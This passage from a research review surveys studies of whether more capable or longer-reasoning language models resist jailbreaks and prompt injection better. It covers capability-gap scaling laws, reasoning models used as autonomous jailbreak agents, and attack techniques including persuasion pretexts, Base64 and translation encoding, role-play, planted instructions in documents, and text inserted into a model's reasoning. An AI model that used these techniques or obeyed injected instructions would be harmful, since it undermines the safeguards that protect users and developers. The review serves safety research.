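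Some of these irregularities may be chance, because most studies test only one model of each size. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 one-billion-parameter models, using 25 sets of pretraining data and varying the random seeds, which control details such as the order of the training examples. The choice of data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. The rest came from differences between training runs on the same data, though both estimates have wide uncertainty.

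The seeds had an even larger effect on which jailbreaks worked. Chang and colleagues tested 91 jailbreak templates on models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, and the most effective template for one model was also the most effective for another in only 27% of cases. When a template works better on a large model than on a small one, the difference may therefore be due more to those two training runs than to size. Chance is less likely to explain a drop as large and steady as the one Pal measured in Qwen2.5, but it could easily produce a modest peak in the middle of a family.

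## Automated attackers against targets of rising capability

Comparisons within a model family usually test different targets against the same attack. But attackers improve too, especially now that they can have a language model write and revise their jailbreaks. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) therefore varies the capability of both attacker and target. Its results are the strongest quantitative evidence that more capable models are harder to jailbreak, although the protection depends on how capable the attacker is.

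The study covers more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, with 29 different targets. In all four of its attacks, one model tries to persuade another to answer a request, much as a human red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) would. The requests were the first 50 in HarmBench, and the attacker had up to 25 attempts at each.

More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored higher on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, also tended to succeed more often. The attacks relied on persuasion, and persuading a model probably takes some of the same knowledge as persuading a person.

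### The capability-gap curve

To put attackers and targets on one scale, Panfilov and colleagues converted each model's benchmark score *p* into a logit, the natural logarithm of its odds of answering correctly:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Logits spread out the scores near the top of a test, where a few extra points can mean far fewer errors. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the logit, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.75. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, so it is positive when the attacker is more capable. The formula for the attack success rate is then:

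logit(ASR) = *k* × gap + *b*

Here *k* measures how strongly success depends on the gap, and *b* sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The median fit has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

If the attacker scores 0.6 on the benchmark and the target scores 0.8, their logits are 0.41 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.98. The right-hand side of the formula is then −2.49, which corresponds to a success rate of about 8%. For two equally capable models, the gap is zero and the success rate is about 31%. If the attacker scores 0.8 and the target 0.6, the success rate is about 71%.

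The relationship is close. After Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models, a fitted line accounted for 83% of the variation in results (R² = 0.83).

### Doubts about the intercept

The three percentages above follow from the formula, but they are probably too low. The paper's appendix uses the same form of equation and lists a separate slope and intercept for each target. Excluding the early Llama models, 19 of the 23 intercepts are positive and their median is about 1.2, so the formula's *b* of −0.79 can't be the typical intercept. With an intercept of 1.2, an attacker succeeds on about 77% of requests to an equally capable target, not 31%.

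One explanation is that −0.79 is the gap at which half the requests succeed. The formula would then be:

logit(ASR) = *k* × (gap − *b*)

This version has an intercept of 1.73 × 0.79, or about 1.37, which is close to the median in the appendix. It also fits the paper's statement that success drops sharply once the target overtakes the attacker. If *b* were simply added, success would fall below 50% while the attacker was still more capable than the target. The table compares the two versions.

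| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | ASR with *b* added (%) | ASR with *b* as a shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.98 | 8 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 31 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 71 | 96 |

The trend has the same direction and steepness in both versions. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. But the versions give different estimates of how safe a target is when it is moderately more capable than its attacker. A developer relying on the lower figure in the top row would expect the attack to succeed on fewer than one request in ten, when it might succeed on four in ten.

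These percentages also depend on the budget of 25 attempts. If an attacker succeeds on 8% of requests with 25 attempts, and further attempts are independent and equally likely to work on every request, 250 attempts would succeed on about 57%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true rise would be smaller. But an attacker less capable than the target can make up for some of the difference by making more attempts.

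### Is it the target's capability that protects it?

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line for each target, so each slope measures only how much attack success rises as attackers improve. Comparing the lines for different targets shows whether more capable targets are harder to jailbreak.

If capability gave targets no protection, a given attacker would do equally well against all of them. Success against each target would still rise with the attacker's capability, and it would still be lower when the attacker was weaker than the target. The lack of protection would show up in the intercepts, which would be higher for more capable targets. With a slope of 1.73, the intercept for a target scoring 0.8 would be about 1.7 higher than for one scoring 0.6.

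An R² of 0.83 supports the idea of protection only to the extent that the gap predicts success better than the attacker's score alone does. The intercepts vary between targets, with four of the 23 negative and the median well above zero, so attackers with the same advantage did much better against some targets than others.

Developers' safety efforts may explain part of both that variation and the trend. The benchmark score measures what a model knows and how well it reasons, but there is no comparable measure of how much work its developer put into refusals. More capable models also tend to be newer and to have had more safety training, so some of the protection that appears to come from capability may come from that training.

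The four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their benchmark scores would predict, apparently because Meta had trained them heavily to refuse. Leaving them out makes sense for describing the trend among the other models, but it removes the clearest cases in which safety training mattered more than capability, and it makes the remaining relationship look tighter. A developer could not safely infer from the curve that a more capable model needs less safety training.

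The type of attack also limits how far the result generalizes. All four attacks use ordinary persuasion, which nearly any chat model can understand, so the targets differ mainly in whether they recognize the pretext, and more capable targets are plausibly better at this. The curve is therefore little evidence about cipher attacks, which some targets understand much better than others.

The curve may help explain why Ehghaghi and colleagues found almost no difference in attack success rates between small and larger Qwen2.5 models when a second language model rewrote the requests. If the rewriting model was far more capable than all of them, the curve would predict success rates near 100% against each. Extra capability in the target noticeably lowers the success rate only when the target is almost as capable as the attacker.

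### Why the forecast for human attackers is fragile

Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to predict that human red-teamers will become less and less effective as models improve. This assumes that success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, which should widen because people don't become much more capable from year to year. To place people on the scale, the researchers assigned the human attacker a benchmark score of 0.898.

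The forecast depends heavily on how *b* enters the formula. Against a target that scores 0.95, the human attacker would succeed on about 11% of requests if *b* is added and about 51% if it is a shift. Against a target that scores 0.98, those rates would fall to 2% and 17%. Human red-teaming is therefore close to losing its usefulness if *b* is added, but would remain useful for longer if *b* is a shift.

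The human score matters almost as much. If it were 0.80 instead of 0.898, the attacker's odds of success against any target would be about a quarter as high. The right number is hard to determine, because people who are good at jailbreaking aren't necessarily good at multiple-choice science and law questions. They have practice at jailbreaking, and they can share discoveries or spend a whole day on one request. They can also use a language model to help, in which case their capability as attackers isn't fixed.

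The scale becomes unreliable near the top. Under the fitted slope, a target's improvement from 0.60 to 0.62 would reduce an attacker's odds of success by about 13%, while an improvement from 0.97 to 0.99 would reduce them by about 86%. At that level, a few ambiguous or wrongly marked questions could completely change the forecast, even though they have nothing to do with how easily someone can talk the model out of a refusal.

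The curve also comes from models attacking models. Tests with human attackers have found only a weak correlation between a target's capability and its resistance, perhaps because people use whatever works, not just persuasion. The forecast is better read as a reason to check whether human red-teaming is becoming less effective than as an estimate of when that will happen.

### An earlier study with the opposite sign

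In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had already looked for a correlation between capability and resistance. They asked whether benchmarks meant to measure safety actually measure general ability, in which case a developer could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. They computed a capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 standard benchmarks, using the single dimension along which the models' results differed most. They then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on each safety test.

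They first recoded every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model. For jailbreaks, they used the share of attacks that failed. A negative correlation therefore means more capable models were less safe.

| Test | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with training compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| Jailbreaks written by a model (TAP) | −42.8 | −22.5 |
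| Optimized strings (GCG) | −28.4 | −9.2 |
| Deliberately tricky reasoning questions (ANLI) | 81.5 | 86.1 |

More capable models were somewhat less resistant to all three kinds of jailbreak, but the correlations are weak. With 26 models, any correlation between about −39% and 39% could easily be due to chance, and only the TAP result falls outside that range. If anything, the jailbreak results suggest the opposite of what Panfilov and colleagues found, although they cite the study as agreeing with theirs.

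The disagreement is hard to explain as a difference between kinds of attack, because TAP resembles the attacks behind the capability-gap curve. In TAP, a language model writes persuasive prompts in ordinary language and keeps refining the promising ones. But Ren and colleagues tested transfer attacks, which reuse prompts prepared in advance on each target. An attacker who can't react to a particular target has less chance to exploit its weaknesses, so these attacks test how targets respond to a fixed set of prompts. More capable targets didn't do better on that test, although the curve predicts that they should.

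Differences in the models tested could account for this. The smallest, a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters, may have failed to produce harmful answers because it couldn't produce coherent ones. Such failures count as resistance if the score is simply the share of failed attacks. The sample also included Llama-2 7B Chat, which had a below-average capability score. If it resisted as strongly as the early Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues left out, it would have lowered the correlation. All 26 models are now well out of date, and safety training in 2024 varied greatly between developers.

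The positive correlation for ANLI comes from an older kind of robustness test, in which people wrote questions to fool the language models of the time. Ren and colleagues conclude that such tests now mostly measure general ability. In AdvGLUE, another older test, the questions contain typos and misleading rewordings, and scores had a 65.5% correlation with capability, compared with 61.7% for the original questions. The more capable models were better at the questions themselves, so their scores are not evidence that capability protects against jailbreaks.

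The study found a much stronger relationship between capability and hazardous knowledge. Capability had a −87.5% correlation with scores on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons, which were recoded so that more knowledge counted as less safe. Even if two models are equally hard to jailbreak, the more capable one will usually be able to provide more dangerous information.

### Reasoning models as attackers

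The capability-gap curve also implies that if a target's safety depends on its capability relative to the attacker's, progress in language models makes attackers stronger as well as making targets harder to fool.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested how much of a jailbreak a human attacker can delegate to a model. They used four reasoning models as attackers, which plan in a hidden scratchpad before they reply. Each received general instructions and a harmful request from a set of 70, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models without further human help. Three language models rated each of the targets' replies from 0 to 5, and only a reply detailed enough for a layperson to follow could earn a 5.

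The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that on 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the top score. A typical pairing succeeded much less often. The share of requests on which an attacker succeeded against at least one target was 90% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 13% for Qwen3 235B.

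When the researchers put the same requests to the targets directly, the most compliant one, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring reply to 4% of them, compared with 90% in conversation with the attackers. The attackers mostly relied on flattery and on educational or hypothetical pretexts, and added little to the strategies in their instructions.

Hagendorff and colleagues call the result an "alignment regression", because each generation of reasoning models could be used to undermine the safeguards of earlier ones. That goes a little beyond what they tested. They didn't run weaker or non-reasoning attackers under the same instructions, so they can't tell how much of the success came from reasoning. The evidence that attackers improve with capability comes from Panfilov and colleagues. Hagendorff's group shows that by 2025 a capable attacker no longer needed elaborate software around it or an expert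 to direct it.

Qwen3 235B's poor result also shows that a large reasoning model isn't necessarily a good attacker. It often told the target its plan, although it had been instructed not to, and the target then refused. At other times it lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Both are failures to follow instructions over a long conversation. Better instruction-following would fix them, so the ability that developers want for ordinary users also makes a model more useful for attacking other models.

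The targets' results don't closely follow their capability. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply.

| Target | Requests with a top-scoring reply (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33 |
| o4-mini | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 |

Llama 3.1 70B was older than most of these models and not among the most capable, yet it resisted the attacks about as well as o4-mini, a reasoning model, and far better than DeepSeek-V3. This order does not follow capability, and differences in how developers trained their models to refuse are a more likely cause, as they were for the early Llama models. With 70 requests, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B could be as low as 23% or as high as 45%, but either is far from DeepSeek-V3's.

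These models are all more than a year old, so the rates themselves don't describe current systems. The three judges also agreed only moderately on individual scores, and the researchers could check the accuracy of only some of the harmful answers.

Automated attackers have also moved beyond persuasion. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes agents that take a goal in plain language, choose the attacks, run them and score the results. The agents can encode a request in Base64, translate it into a language with little training text, or give the target a role to play. In a test by the security company Dreadnode, one operator used such an agent to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. That number doesn't show how many attacks worked, but it suggests that attackers will be able to try both persuasion, which a capable target may be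 better at resisting, and unusual formats, which its abilities may make it more vulnerable to.

Under the capability-gap curve, a developer who replaces a model scoring 0.8 with one scoring 0.9 will see no change in attack success if the attackers' models have made the same improvement. A model that stays in use while attackers improve becomes less safe. If it scores 0.8 and the best available attacker goes from 0.8 to 0.9, the odds of a successful attack rise about fourfold, whichever way *b* enters the formula. Panfilov and colleagues also point out that progress in open models increases the risk to systems already in service.

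Some attackers, including DeepSeek-R1, sometimes identified the material they had obtained as harmful and withdrew from the conversation on ethical grounds. Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to build on this by training models to refuse to jailbreak other models. Such training could restrain people who use a model through its developer's service, but it would do less to restrain those who download an open model, because they can train the refusals away, as the makers of Dolphin did with Mixtral.

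## Experiments that vary how long a model reasons

The capability-gap curve can't separate a target's capability from the effort its developer put into safety training. Experiments that vary reasoning time come closer to doing so, because they hold the model's training fixed. If attacks succeed less often when the same model reasons for longer, better safety training can't explain the drop.

Some researchers request a level of reasoning effort through the developer's system. Others cut the reasoning off at a set length and prompt the model to continue if it stops early. The crudest method is to switch reasoning off, which can change other things too. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), the switch for Qwen-3-32B also changed the output format, the allocation of tokens and the rule for when to stop. With reasoning off, an attack got past one defence in June 2026, although that defence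 had stopped it in all 40 runs in April. The defence stopped it again in all seven runs in October, so the June result isn't good evidence about the effect of reasoning.

### Teaching a model to reason about a safety policy

Longer reasoning can help a model refuse only if some of that reasoning is about whether to refuse. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the method behind o1's refusal of a request in ROT13, aims to make this happen. In ordinary safety training, developers use a written policy to label or rank example answers, and the model has to infer the policy from the examples. In deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the policy itself:

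1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model prompts together with the relevant part of the policy, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
3. A second model, which can see the policy, filters out poor examples.
4. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
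5. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for answers that the second model rates highly under the policy.

Reasoning could let a model use its abilities to recognize harm. If the model decodes a cipher while reasoning, it can compare the resulting plain text with a policy it knows, so it may not need safety training examples in that cipher. Mismatched generalization should then be less of a problem, provided the model still recalls the policy when a request is in an unfamiliar format.

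OpenAI reports that o1 had a better trade-off than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in both its reasoning and its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### Attacks on a clear rule

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied only reasoning time. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which they had not trained against the attacks. Many of the tests were not jailbreaks in the usual sense. In one, the model was given a math problem and told to ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled that block and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply it by seven. Researchers can easily check whether such an attack has worked.

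For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the attack success rate on the mathematics problems tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. This held for many-shot prompts and for an AI attacker that could make 25 attempts. Longer reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions planted in web pages, to zero in most settings.

More reasoning did not always make attacks less successful right away. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, the attack rarely worked if the model had almost no time to reason, probably because the model couldn't yet carry out the attacker's pattern. Giving the same model a little more time made the attack more successful, and giving it a lot more made the attack fail.

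In these tests, following instructions well protects the model. The prompt contains a rule about what to ignore, and extra reasoning helps the model follow it. A harmful request usually comes with no such rule. The user's instruction is the attack, and the model has to recall its developer's policy and decide whether it applies. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for safe behaviour: the model can tell instructions from other text, a clear policy exists, the model can recall the policy, and it can apply the policy to unfamiliar cases. They say their results concern only the last condition.

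Reasoning helped less when the attack was in an image. A version of o1 that can process images mislabeled 46% of pictures that attackers had subtly altered to mislead another model, and still mislabeled 39% at the longest reasoning setting. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra reasoning helps only if a model's training has prepared it to follow instructions about inputs like these.

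The researchers attacked three versions of an image model called LLaVA by adjusting a picture to force a chosen reply, while the prompt told the model to disregard any text in the picture. That instruction made the version with the most training on altered images much harder to attack. It made little difference to the version with less of this training and appeared to make the untrained version easier to attack, although each result comes from only two runs. In a separate reasoning model, extra reasoning added little protection until the researchers retrained the part that processes images. A model therefore needs to understand its input to defend itself, just as it needs to understand a cipher before an attack written in that cipher can work.

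### Harmful requests

For harmful requests, the benefit of longer reasoning depended on whether the attacker could adapt. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each request by the most harmful tenth of the replies. The scores improved almost steadily with reasoning time. But at every reasoning level, an AI attacker that could rewrite its prompt after each failure succeeded within a few attempts.

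The researchers attribute this mainly to the scoring. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose, for example by turning a request for help in evading detection into a general comparison of privacy tools. OpenAI's policy allows an answer to the general question, but the judge compared that answer with the original request and could count it as a successful attack. If the model broke no rule, more reasoning about the rules would not have changed its answer. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers support it with examples rather than a count of how many successes were permitted answers.

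Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels the model was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

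People needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, the true ratio could be from about 1.1 to 3.7, assuming attempts are independent. The three middle levels hardly differ. The percentages in the bottom row somewhat exaggerate the benefit, because every prompt tried at the lowest level had already worked against more reasoning, while every prompt tried at the highest had worked only against less.

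Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the limit on each model's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the shortest limit and 75% at the longest, and it resisted about 60% and 80% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

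Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to explicit instructions in the prompt about what to ignore or protect. They suggest that harmful requests are more ambiguous, so extra reasoning gives the model less guidance. They tested direct harmful requests without jailbreaks, so we can't tell from this result whether reasoning helps a model recognize harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

Even where longer reasoning doesn't prevent a jailbreak, it can make the answer more useful, as Zhu and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6.

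### Reasoning models against plain ones

Some comparisons between reasoning models and plain models show much larger differences, but they don't hold training fixed. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) used an attacking model that holds several conversations with its target in parallel, drops the unpromising ones and changes tactics after a refusal. The attack succeeded on 97 of 100 harmful requests against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, but on only 42 of the same requests against Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version. It also took about twice as many queries in total against the reasoning version.

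The gap is too large to be due to chance. Young treats the two as one model with reasoning switched on or off, but also lists them as separate models. If Moonshot AI gave the reasoning version different safety training, that could explain part of the gap. Reasoning also didn't guarantee safety, since the attack worked on 96% of requests to Cogito 2.1, which Young also classes as a reasoning model.

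The same model ran the attacks and served as the main judge. A separate safety classifier agreed with it on 79% of a sample and labeled fewer responses harmful, so the success rates may be somewhat too high. Across all ten models in the study, attack success barely correlated with model size (−0.12), but with so few models, only a correlation of about 0.65 or more would be distinguishable from chance.

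Two studies found that reasoning made smaller or cheaper models less safe. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 52.0% on safety with reasoning and 75.6% without, and Pangu-Embedded-7B scored 75.0% with and 99.8% without. The paper suggests that each reasoning step gives an attack another chance to influence the model. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), turning on reasoning in Qwen-Flash made prompt injections more successful in nearly all scenarios.

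The direction of the effect can also vary by attack. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared a plain model with a reasoning model in each of three model families, using 35 sets of prompts that covered seven kinds of attack. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | DeepSeek: plain | DeepSeek: reasoning | Llama: plain | Llama: reasoning | Qwen: plain | Qwen: reasoning |
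|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (persuasion refined by a model) | 4 | 82 | 48 | 26 | 41 | 82 |
| Appended string | 0 | 47 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Role-play | 26 | 26 | 60 | 66 | 26 | 31 |
| Terminal control codes | 59 | 55 | 34 | 42 | 55 | 62 |
| Prompt injection | 52 | 53 | 82 | 68 | 68 | 54 |
| Requests for malware | 90 | 64 | 75 | 71 | 89 | 62 |
| Malicious web-page scripts | 37 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 13 | 10 |

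TAP worked on reasoning models 63% of the time and on plain models 31%, averaged over the three families. The reasoning models were better at refusing requests for malware or malicious scripts, where the harm is obvious. Krishna and colleagues suggest that plain models often ignored an odd string at the end of a prompt, while reasoning models interpreted it and therefore followed it.

In the study's overall average, attacks succeeded slightly less often on reasoning models (42.5%) than on plain ones (45.5%). Role-play has a lot of weight in that average because it supplied 17 of the 35 sets. If each of the seven kinds of attack counts equally, attacks succeeded slightly more often on reasoning models (45.1%) than on plain ones (44.4%). So the study doesn't support a general claim that either type of model is easier to jailbreak.

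The TAP result also comes from few prompts. The percentages all match fractions of 27, which would fit each model answering nine prompts three times. A rise from 1 success in 27 to 22 in 27 is too large to be chance on those prompts, but other prompts might give a different result.

The pairs are also not closely matched. The plain Qwen model specialises in code, and the Llama pair compares a 70-billion-parameter Meta model with a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. Reasoning appears to protect against TAP in the Llama family but to increase vulnerability to it in the other two, so the developers' training may matter more than reasoning.

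### When attackers can read or influence the reasoning

Most commercial developers hide their models' full reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open model can read it. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests on the reasoning alone and found that longer reasoning now made every result worse. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

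Some of this loss is unavoidable. Lengthening a text can add harmful material but never removes any, so small risks add up over many tokens as they do over many attempts. If every token has at least a 0.01% chance of being harmful, regardless of the tokens before it, the chance of at least one harmful token is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real risks vary from token to token, but the calculation shows why a model can look less safe simply because it has written more.

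Whether the loss matters depends on what the attacker wants. If a model considers a planted instruction in its reasoning but ignores it in its answer, the attack has usually failed. But if the reasoning contains a password or detailed instructions for causing harm, a refusal at the end comes too late. Shorter or hidden reasoning would help in that case, even if longer reasoning produced a better final answer.

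Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove every risk. Some models can use tools while they reason, so a bad step can have consequences before the model answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this and found that Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Users can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants extracted it from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times per model, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

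An attacker who can't read a model's reasoning may still be able to change its length. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made attacks on it more successful. o1-preview resisted the prompt much better. Except at the lowest reasoning level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in a typical case. The researchers think that models sometimes get stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might learn to cause. Another possible explanation is that some cases are harder, which both lengthens the reasoning and makes attacks more likely to succeed.

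People who run an open model can also write part of its reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models a harmless question and inserted a harmful one, with a short jailbreak, into their reasoning. The inserted text looked like the model's own thought, which the model could then continue. They tested three model families, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 200 harmful questions and ten jailbreaks. In each family, the smallest model gave the fewest harmful answers and was the most likely to return to the user's question.

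When Yang and colleagues asked models to judge whether a thought was irrelevant, accuracy was high and generally rose with size. But when they inserted the opening of an irrelevant thought while the models were solving ordinary problems, the smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In 28 of 30 failures that they read from the largest model, it had continued the inserted thought. In most of these failures the model did check its work, but only the details of the wrong problem.

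Among the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, larger models resisted better when nearly the same jailbreak came in the user's message, which reversed the order. This may be because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests from users, but not to reject harmful text in their own reasoning. Models that are better at continuing a line of reasoning would then be more vulnerable to a jailbreak placed there. This would be a case of mismatched generalization in which safety training fails to carry over to a different location in the text, rather than to a different format such as a cipher.

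Users of most commercial models can't edit the reasoning directly, but text from a tool or a web page may enter it. Attackers can also send ordinary messages containing text that imitates reasoning. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that marking such text as the model's own thought matters more for some models than for others.

### What the reasoning is about

Longer reasoning lets a model do more of what it has learned to do, which may not include thinking about safety. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to reason only about mathematics and science. It resisted jailbreaks less well than the best models of its size, but improved after the researchers trained it on examples of reasoning about safety.

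Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement between studies. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason about its safety policies, while many of the open models in the less favourable studies learned to reason mainly from problems with checkable answers. But the studies also differ in model size, attack and scoring, so nobody can yet attribute the disagreement to training alone.

Reasoning doesn't reliably make a model better at spotting an attack. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), Gemini, Claude and GPT models classified prompts as attacks or harmless, and all of them did better without reasoning. The models had only a small reasoning budget, so a larger one might have changed the result. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar failure in a task unrelated to jailbreaks. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B responded almost identically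 to sources with valid statistics and sources with impossible ones, whether or not they reasoned first.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning can help detect harmful content, but that reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as models that don't reason. Both findings can hold if models don't use this ability unless something prompts them to. Shayegani and colleagues saw an extreme case in the model that favored refusal in its reasoning but marked people in the image anyway.

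Steering a model's reasoning may prevent jailbreaks better than changing how long it reasons. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks in text and images. Steering the first few reasoning steps towards safety lowered attack success more than cutting the reasoning short or suppressing it.

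## Instructions hidden in documents and tool results

Prompt injection is a more direct test than jailbreaking of whether better instruction-following makes models easier to exploit. The user is honest, and the attacker puts instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of an email that tells the reader to delete a database. Deleting a database can be a normal task for a software agent, so whether the agent should do it depends on who is asking. Many tests use instructions that would be harmless from anyone, such as a line in a document telling the model to print the word "Hacked". A model that prints the word has obeyed the wrong source without breaking any safety rule.

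The three factors behind a successful jailbreak need only one change to fit this case:

P(success) = P(understands the injected instruction) × P(obeys it, given understanding) × P(carries it out properly, given both)

The first and third factors should rise with capability, but the second could rise or fall depending on training. A better instruction-follower will be easier to hijack if it has been trained to follow whatever instruction it reads. If it has been trained to do what the user wants, it should summarize the email and leave the database alone.

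The formula doesn't include refusal, which limits what these tests can show about jailbreaks. A model could obey every harmless instruction hidden in a document and still refuse every request for help with a weapon.

### Early results on size

The best-known early evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, one of which was prompt injection. Each prompt asked the model to repeat or capitalize sentences, gave some examples, and told it not to follow any instructions in the sentences that came next. The final sentence contained a command, which the model was supposed to copy out like any other text.

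The smallest models did badly because they couldn't do even the basic copying task. Performance improved until training used roughly 10^21 arithmetic operations, then got worse in every series of models. Some series only got worse because all their models were above that point. McKenzie and colleagues think the larger models had begun to follow the injected commands. In support, they note that the worst results among large models came from two series with extra training to follow instructions.

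This result doesn't translate into an attack success rate, because the contest scored this task by loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the right continuation. If that probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.92 to 2.30, but the model might have given the wrong answer in both cases and only become more confident in it. Most of the models were also trained only on next-word prediction.

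Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, tried a similar attack on translation. They asked six families of models to translate questions, each preceded by an instruction to answer the question instead. They counted an output as a translation if it ended in a question mark.

The trend with model size depended on the model family and the prompt. In GPT-3 and InstructGPT, accuracy on translations from English into German and French peaked at a middle size and then dropped sharply. But two later GPT-3.5 models, which the paper treats as the same size as the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, did much better. Llama 2 got worse with size when the prompt contained no worked example, but this also happened without an injected instruction. Adding a single worked example removed the decline. The two T5 families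 showed no clear trend.

A third early study compared models by instruction-following ability as well as size. In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023), eight models answered questions from search results that contained a second, harmless question. The system prompt told them to ignore instructions in the search results. One of the study's measures was:

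discrimination rate = accuracy on the user's question / (accuracy on the user's question + accuracy on the injected question)

A rate of 1 means the model answers only the user, and a rate of 0 means it answers only the attacker.

Li and colleagues found no steady link between robustness and either size or instruction-following ability. Zephyr-7B scored 90.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow users' instructions, yet it was the easiest of the eight models to mislead. Vicuna-33B scored slightly lower, at 89.0%, and resisted better than most of the other open models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had the highest score, 92.7%, but was no more robust than smaller models. Alpaca-7B scored only 26.5% and also resisted poorly. Li and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained their models to follow any instruction in the prompt, wherever it appeared.

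### Newer models without a special defence

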